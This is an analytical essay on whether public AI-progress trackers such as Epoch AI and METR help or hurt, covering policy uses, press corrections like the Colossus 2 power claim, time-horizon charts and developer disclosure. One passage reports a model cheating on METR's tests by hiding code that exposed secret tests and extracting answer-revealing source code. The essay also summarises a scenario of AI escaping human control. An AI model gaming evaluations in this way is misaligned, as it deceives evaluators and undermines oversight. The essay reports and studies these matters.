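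Trend data have also supported oversight. The safety duties in the EU's AI Act and California's law both depend on a compute threshold, which is easier to design if somebody has estimated how much compute existing models used. The UK AI Security Institute hired Epoch even though the institute's own job is to find dangerous abilities. Soto and colleagues' indicators could help a central bank notice early if AI starts to put people out of work.

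Better information doesn't guarantee regulation, however. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on advanced AI in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues worry that politicians can always ask for more evidence, as the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries did for decades. They also argue that researchers produce more evidence on effects that are easy to measure. Trackers follow this pattern. They measure chips and test scores well, but they provide much less evidence about whether a future model will escape human control, and their charts of time horizons don't give officials proof of harm.

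Newsom signed the later California law in 2025, after a group of experts wrote him a report. The law mostly requires companies to disclose information, and Casper and colleagues think governments should start with such requirements when evidence is scarce. This suggests that evidence about AI helps most when a politician can use it to justify a modest step.

Whether informing a government helps depends on how it responds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that informing a government has a 10% chance of leading to a law that adds 100 days of preparation, and a 30% chance of leading to a building programme that brings frontier AI forward by 20 days. The expected gain is 10 days and the expected loss is 6, so informing the government helps. If the programme brings AI forward by 40 days instead, the expected loss is 12 days and informing the government does harm. The evidence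 on governments isn't good enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. The present American government seems more likely to build than to regulate, and its choices matter most because the leading laboratories are American.

### *AI 2027* and the vice-president

No forecast has a better-documented route to a senior politician than *AI 2027*. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes an American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while China tries to catch up. In one ending, the Americans keep racing and lose control of their AI, which kills almost everyone, and in the other they slow down long enough to make it safe. Epoch lists one of the forecasts behind the scenario among the works that mention Epoch's research, so some of Epoch's data probably reached the White House through *AI 2027*.

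The following month the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, on his podcast. Vice-President J. D. Vance appeared on the same podcast about a week later and said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

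He had clearly understood one of the main problems in *AI 2027*, but he didn't draw the intended lesson from it. The scenario probably didn't make him more eager to race. At a summit in Paris that February, two months before it came out, he had already said that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety. If anything, he sounded less certain after reading it.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which called for faster permits for data centres, research on controlling AI, and government tests of advanced models for national-security risks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would have welcomed some of this. But the plan doesn't cite *AI 2027*, and the government had been testing models since the Biden administration, so there is no good evidence that the scenario moved American policy toward either faster development or more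 caution.

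## What do journalists and civil society gain from public trackers?

Journalists, campaigners and researchers at small nonprofits can ask an AI company for documents, but unlike some governments, they can't force it to hand them over. They can request permits and other records from public bodies, but most of what a company knows about its models never reaches a public body.

Few journalists or civil society groups can afford commercial research. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) say in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that they have identified more than 9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. But the notes that show the individual sites went to subscribers of SemiAnalysis's data-centre model, so a reporter without a subscription can't check the figure.

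The remaining source is company statements, which companies can edit. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that a draft of SpaceX's stock-market filing gave the cost of its first two computing clusters at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as $2.7 million per megawatt. The published filing did not include the figure. The public found out about the deletion because PitchBook, a financial data company, had seen the draft.

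Epoch AI's work suits journalists and civil society groups. Anyone can republish it for free if they credit the source, and in *For press*, Epoch promises journalists data and expert comment, usually within a few hours.

### A million visitors

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Its website had 987,000 active users, 4.3 times as many as the year before.

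These numbers show that Epoch reached many people, but not that those people learned anything. Someone who opens a page for ten seconds counts as a user, and so does an engineer at an AI laboratory. Epoch's most visited page was the front page of its benchmarking hub, which probably appeals most to people who already follow AI closely. Its newsletter had 10,300 subscribers, about 1% of the number of website users, so most visitors probably had only a passing interest. A mention can be anything from an investigation that depends on Epoch's data to one number near the end of an article. Particular stories are better evidence of what journalists gain.

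### Was Colossus 2 a gigawatt?

On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running. He called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch replied that the site had nowhere near enough cooling. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) reports that Epoch estimated from satellite images that the cooling equipment could support about 350 megawatts. That wasn't enough, even in winter, to run the 550,000 chips that news reports had attributed to the site. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in May at the earliest.

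Later evidence supports Epoch. SpaceX's filing describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 processors using about 210 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) concludes that only this cluster was running in January. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, from November, cites commercial analysts who put the site's power generation in January at only 0.4 gigawatts. It also reports that in late September, eight months after the original announcement, Musk said 550,000 chips were working.

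Epoch's forecast of May also looks about right. Epoch later estimated that the computing equipment could draw 490 megawatts in early April and 946 in mid-June. A data centre typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, so the total would be roughly 640 megawatts in April and 1,230 in June. Epoch used SpaceX's filing for some of these figures, though, so they aren't a fully independent check on its January estimate.

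A reporter could have tried to do the same work without Epoch. Satellite pictures of one site are affordable, but the reporter would have needed an expert to interpret them. SemiAnalysis's clients could probably have looked up the answer. The reporter could also have asked xAI for free, but xAI had made the claim.

This is one of the clearest examples of the benefit that defenders of trackers describe. xAI already knew how much power it was using, and any rival that subscribed to SemiAnalysis's model could probably have worked it out, but most journalists and their readers had no other quick way to find out. The correction may even have slowed the race slightly, since a competitor who believed Musk might have rushed to catch up.

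The correction made the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, but it didn't reach everyone. A day after Epoch's post, La Opinión's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume tanta energía electrica* (2026) still told Spanish-speaking readers that the site used more electricity than San Francisco at peak demand. The German article *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*, from Hardwareluxx, repeated the gigawatt claim and cited an Epoch chart to show how quickly xAI builds. Epoch had helped make the claim believable. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February 2026, so anyone who remembered this would have thought xAI was only a few weeks early.

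### A mathematics score that nobody else could check

Epoch's test of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 also gave journalists a story they couldn't have produced themselves. The released model scored about 10% on FrontierMath, compared with the 25% OpenAI had advertised.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, explains why this doesn't mean OpenAI lied. OpenAI's chief research officer had said in December that the high score came from internal tests with a lot of computing power, and OpenAI had published a lower score alongside it. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, an OpenAI employee said the company had since adjusted the model to make it cheaper and more useful. So a careful reporter could have warned readers in December that the 25% might not apply to the product, but only a test of the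 released model could show how large the gap was.

Almost nobody else could have run that test, because the problems are secret. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says Epoch can test any model and publish the results, but can't share the questions and answers without OpenAI's written permission. Journalists therefore had to trust Epoch, which had taken OpenAI's money to create the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known the details of this arrangement, and Epoch admits it should have been more open with them. Three months before the o3 test, Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch then published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which is decent evidence of Epoch's independence. Still, journalists would be better off with a second tester who had no ties to OpenAI.

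### What local campaigners need

Campaigners against data centres often need different facts from those AI researchers want. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes how people who live near xAI's sites are fighting over permits and pollution from dozens of temporary gas turbines. Estimates of computing power don't help them much. Cleanview, another tracker, is closer to what they need. It reports that the older Colossus 1 site had permission for 15 turbines, but that aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. Campaigners could also hire a plane or read the permits themselves, which may be enough for a dispute about a single site.

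Trackers help journalists and civil society groups compare sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examines seven large US campuses in OpenAI's Stargate project and finds that at least three will generate power on site from natural gas, while at least six will use cooling systems that don't evaporate water. A campaigner who reads this might decide to complain about the gas rather than the water. The information could make a campaign more accurate without making it more hostile to the company.

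Trackers also depend on journalists. Epoch's sources for Colossus 2 include a *Wall Street Journal* profile of xAI's data centres, and satellite images could not have revealed the cost that SpaceX deleted from its filing.

### What do people take from METR's chart?

METR's time-horizon chart has spread much further than most research on AI risk. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong essay, calls it perhaps the most famous result in all of AI safety. In discussing whose decisions the chart informs, the essay names AI safety researchers first, but defenders of trackers most want to reach people outside the field.

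METR wanted the measure to be easy to understand. Its researcher David Rein told Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the link between a task's length and real work should be very direct. But people misunderstand the measure without realizing it. *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes the trend as growth in the length of task that AI can "reliably perform", but METR's main chart shows the task length at which a model fails half the time.

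In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors responded to such misreadings in a note for METR. He still believed in the core results, but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

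He also warned that the horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. It is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A company that needs a task done correctly 98% of the time can't use the 50% figure. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length.

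Forecasts built on the chart are even easier to misread. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier or harder than the last by some factor. According to the METR note, changing that factor alone can move the forecast arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A news story that gives only one of those dates leaves out how much the forecast depends on this assumption.

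### Fourteen tasks

The note partly answered *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025. The post pointed out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one more of them raises a model's score on that group by 7 percentage points.

The post's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The estimate was that low because the model solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. There were only six of those tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A model that can solve 30% of such tasks would fail all six about 12% of the time by chance.

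The author also noted that METR had published the topics of its tasks. A company could train its models on similar problems and get a longer horizon without improving much at anything else. The author didn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but companies were already training heavily on programming and cybersecurity for commercial reasons. Rein had similarly conceded to Filan that METR measures what developers focus on, so its results may overstate what AI can do elsewhere.

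A METR employee who co-wrote the original paper accepted some of this criticism. He replied that the small number of tasks and their narrow range were near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate the measure. The criticism of the curve was less convincing. The post had suggested that METR's choice of formula produced the exponential trend almost automatically, but another METR employee tried a different formula and still found exponential growth. A reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and found a similar trend, with wider error margins.

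How fast AI progress looks depends more on the choice of units than on the choice of curve. One commenter observed that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 solved 70%, yet Opus's time horizon was about twice as long. A chart of success rates might have made the same year's progress look disappointing. METR has a good reason to use hours, because the extra tasks that better models solve tend to be much longer. But a reader who sees only the time-horizon chart won't know that the latest doubling corresponds to a rise of five percentage points in the success rate.

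METR then enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026 and introduced a harder collection in November. These changes address the shortage of long tasks better than they address the narrow range of subjects. The earlier results were still good enough for the long-run trend, but much less suitable for ranking the latest models or deciding whether progress had sped up in 2025. Most of the longest tasks had only estimated human times, and METR acknowledges in its note that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration. A newspaper could safely have reported that time horizons were doubling every several months, but it would have had weaker evidence for reporting that one company had just overtaken another.

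### Do forecasts change what the public thinks?

The public seems to expect much slower progress than experts do, even on METR's measure. In the spring of 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2037 for members of the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

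The public's answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the time of the survey, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, or one doubling in about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, but the public expected this to take ten years, or about seven years per doubling. People apparently find it hard to imagine exponential growth continuing, even when they expect it to continue for the rest of the year. If so, they could learn something from a well-explained chart.

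There is little direct evidence that AI forecasts would change the public's views on policy. The closest experiment is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts modestly increased concern about unemployment, but only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the forecasts changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

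With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a policy from 50% to 58%, but it could easily have missed a rise of two or three points. Reading a paragraph in a survey is also quite different from following a year of news coverage, and warnings that AI would soon take people's jobs may have sounded less plausible in 2024 than they do now.

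Other studies tested warnings rather than dates. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. This is a problem for campaigners who hope to use trend data, because a chart of AI capabilities lends itself most naturally to warnings about where the trend might end.

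None of these experiments showed people a real chart from METR or Epoch and then tested whether they had understood it. There is therefore no proof that trackers leave the general public better informed, and even less evidence that they increase support for regulation. Surveys over time don't settle the question either. Stanford HAI reports Ipsos data from 30 countries in which people's ratings of their own understanding of AI have hardly changed since 2022. But the latest of those surveys took place in spring 2025, before most of the growth in Epoch's audience, and people can misjudge how well they understand something.

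Campaigners may not need forecasts to win public support. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory reporting of incidents, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Campaigns that already have this support may find tracker data more useful when a company disputes the facts, as with Colossus 2.

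## Would someone else publish the same information?

Defenders of trackers sometimes say that if Epoch or METR hadn't published a number, somebody else would have. If that's true, the tracker's publication did both less harm and less good, but this can't make a harmful publication a good one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chart stays useful for two years and nobody else would ever publish it. Publishing it would bring powerful AI forward by 12 days and help governments and companies prepare as much as 6 extra days would, a net loss of 6 days. Now suppose another organisation would have published the same chart six months later. The first publisher then changes what readers know for only a quarter of the two years. If both effects build up evenly, the acceleration falls to 3 days and the benefit to 1.5 days, so the net loss falls to 1.5 days. If the original benefit were worth 60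 days instead of 6, the net gain would fall from 48 days to 12.

Deadlines can break this symmetry. Suppose a parliament votes on an AI law three months after the chart appears, and the whole 6-day benefit depends on the vote. The substitute would come too late for the vote, so the first publisher would cause all 6 days of benefit but still only 3 days of acceleration, turning the net loss into a net gain of 3 days. The opposite could happen if a large funding round closed before the substitute appeared.

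### Who else publishes what

Epoch's general capability scores are probably the easiest of its data to replace. Artificial Analysis tests new models itself and ranks them on an index. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its headline score on this benchmark was 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the score fell to 62.7% with the foundation's neutral testing software, so a journalist could check OpenAI's claim without using Epoch's data.

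It's harder to find a second source for the length of task a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute publishes reports on trends in AI abilities, but focuses on security risks such as hacking. The 4.2-month doubling time it reported was for METR's 80% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement.

Stanford's AI Index gets much of its data on training compute from Epoch AI, so it isn't an independent substitute. Epoch says the AI Index commissioned data from it in 2025, and a Stanford researcher says his colleagues use Epoch's work "extensively". For chips and data centres, the best alternatives are mostly behind SemiAnalysis's paywall.

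Forecasts have the most publishers, including Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project. Many of these publishers still need the trackers' data. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the ECI to estimate recent software progress for the group's AI timelines model. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour tasks used METR's measure, so someone has to keep measuring time horizons to determine which forecasters were right.

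| Type of data | Main public substitutes | Dependence on Epoch or METR |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Artificial Analysis, ARC Prize Foundation | Low |
| Length of task | UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's own figures | Partial |
| Training compute | Stanford AI Index | High |
| Chips and data centres | Press reports, company filings, some IEA data | Low, but much less detailed |
| Forecasts | Metaculus, Forecasting Research Institute, AI Futures Project | Partial |

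Counting outlets can overstate the chance that someone else would publish a figure, because some outlets may rely on Epoch for it. Suppose three other organisations each appear to have a 50% chance of publishing a figure if Epoch doesn't. If those chances are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will publish it. But if two of them would have copied the figure from Epoch, the chance is only 50%, because only the third could still publish it.

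Epoch and METR aren't fully independent of each other. METR paid for a collaboration with Epoch on a new benchmark of long software projects, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was on Epoch's board in January 2026. But few people have reason to build a free database of AI models while Epoch offers one, so a replacement that nobody can identify now might appear if Epoch closed. It would take time to build and would need a funder.

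### Six months without a new time horizon

METR's chart provides a rough test of what happens when a tracker pauses. METR added models to it on 15 dates between March 2025 and 8 May 2026, with gaps of at most about ten weeks. It then published no new time horizons that it considered reliable until 20 November.

This wasn't a complete surprise. METR (2026) had warned in January that the newest models still failed at relatively few of its tasks, and said it was working on harder ones. Fox wrote "We've just lost our yardstick" in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* when the longest horizon was still 12 hours.

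Cheating was another obstacle to measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR couldn't give a firm figure because the estimate depended so much on how it treated these attempts.

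METR was still testing models during the gap. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which covered five tasks over ten business days. One task was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Four METR researchers also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. These studies were arguably more useful than another point on the chart, but readers couldn't use them to extend the trend line.

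Some readers extended it themselves, using the rule of thumb that five ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so a model that scored ten points higher would have a horizon two doublings longer, or 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal version of the index. He concluded that the most powerful available models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours.

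These estimates came out during the gap, but they didn't really replace METR's. The conversion rule was based on models METR had already measured, and nobody had checked whether it held for stronger ones. Naam calculates that the estimated task lengths at an 80% success rate were 33 times those OpenAI's agents could manage inside the company, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards.

OpenAI's figures were the other main alternative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures cover real work, which METR's chart doesn't measure, and OpenAI broke them down by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run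 finished models.

But OpenAI didn't give every model the same test. Its staff may have assigned different tasks as the agents improved, so a change in the success rate may partly reflect the change in tasks. OpenAI also borrows from the trackers. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI uses its own version of the ECI and finds that its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

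So people who wanted a number mostly found one, although it was often worse or came from a company with an interest in the answer. They didn't trust all of these sources equally. Many moved their forecasts of powerful AI earlier after METR published its findings from Anthropic in early November. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document Anthropic released with Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier already gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

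People were slow to believe the companies, though TheZvi may be right that they should have done so sooner. The companies' statements were therefore a poor substitute for METR's, even though METR relied on the companies' data. How easily a publisher can be replaced depends on whether readers trust the other source, as well as on whether it has the same facts. This also applies to any harm from publishing. If METR's reputation makes a forecast of fast progress more convincing to an investor, a company's press release won't have quite the same effect.

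The gap is still a weak test. The old chart stayed online, and readers could tell from METR's warning about its ceiling that models had become very capable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the gap, so the laboratories evidently didn't need new points on the chart to keep going. Six months is too short to show any effect on investment. When the gap ended, Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their paper that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Any organisation that tried to replace METR would face the same difficulty.

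### What happens when developers disclose less?

A second tracker doesn't help if both need facts that AI companies have stopped publishing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute, which trackers need most.

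OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret in 2023, but Epoch estimated it anyway. There seem to be no similar public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so anyone who wants a figure has to extrapolate. Epoch's 90% interval for growth in training compute is four to six times a year, which compounds to 16 to 36 times over two years. With a range that wide, a regulator could misjudge whether a model has passed a legal threshold, unless the law also lets the regulator ask the company.

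Companies also keep some of their best models private. TheZvi points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Epoch and Artificial Analysis can't correct for the missing models by testing public ones more carefully.

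Some disclosure has increased. OpenAI has started to publish monthly data on how well its agents do research, and Google has released a similar chart for a single period. OpenAI has also shown how its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) has improved over time. TheZvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and suggested using the figure to help pace AI development. OpenAI also says the law should require laboratories to report signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Naam praises OpenAI for this and criticises Anthropic for publishing much less. Developers seem to be disclosing less about what goes into their models, though OpenAI at least is disclosing more about how its models perform. These data are useful, but the company decides what to measure and can stop publishing at any time.

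Outside trackers can get more information by asking developers for access, but they give up some independence in return. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary for Opus 5.5. In the larger study at Anthropic, METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on it. That right is a real safeguard, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence.

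Anthropic has said it will give six METR employees much the same access to its offices and researchers as its own staff, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article notes that companies still decide whether to grant such access, and that the arrangement falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners. A new organisation would have to persuade Anthropic to let it in before it could take METR's place. METR is therefore harder to replace for this work than for its public chart, which anyone with enough money and good tasks could try to copy.

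### Do people already know enough?

Some sceptics think it hardly matters who publishes the next forecast, because the world doesn't need it. In *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold argues that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and achieved very little, while other charities have saved children from malaria and got hens out of cages. He sees little evidence that forecasts have led to better decisions. He thinks people overestimate forecasting's value because they enjoy it as a game.

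Some campaigners for a pause in AI development have a different reason. They think the danger has been clear enough for at least two years, and that a plan that has to change with each forecast update was probably a bad one. They would rather spend the effort on informing the public and lobbying politicians.

In *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute replies that the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national-security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. He gives one example that others can partly check. The institute's forecasters predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon become too easy, and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving cited this work when it invited proposals for better ones. He discloses his stake in the matter and admits that the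 benefits have been far smaller than he hoped.

The confidential examples don't help the case for public trackers much, because companies' private advice would exist even if the institute published nothing. It's also hard to tell whether the advice was good. He concedes that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and a commenter worried that their low estimates of extinction risk could have made companies' safety policies worse. Readers who believed forecasts that underestimated progress would have been late to invest in AI as well as to regulate it.

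The better reply to the campaigners is that they are generalising from themselves. People who have followed AI for years may not need another chart, but most officials, and many of the people who will make the important decisions, haven't reached the same conclusions. A forecast backed by evidence can get their attention when a general warning can't. The campaigners answer that precise dates cause panic and lead people to quibble over the model instead of facing the danger.

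If the sceptics are right that one more forecast changes hardly any decisions, then another forecast can't speed up AI much either. Their argument weakens the case for funding forecasts, but it equally weakens the case that forecasts are dangerous. It doesn't fit well with the response to METR's report in November, which changed the minds of many people who already followed AI closely.
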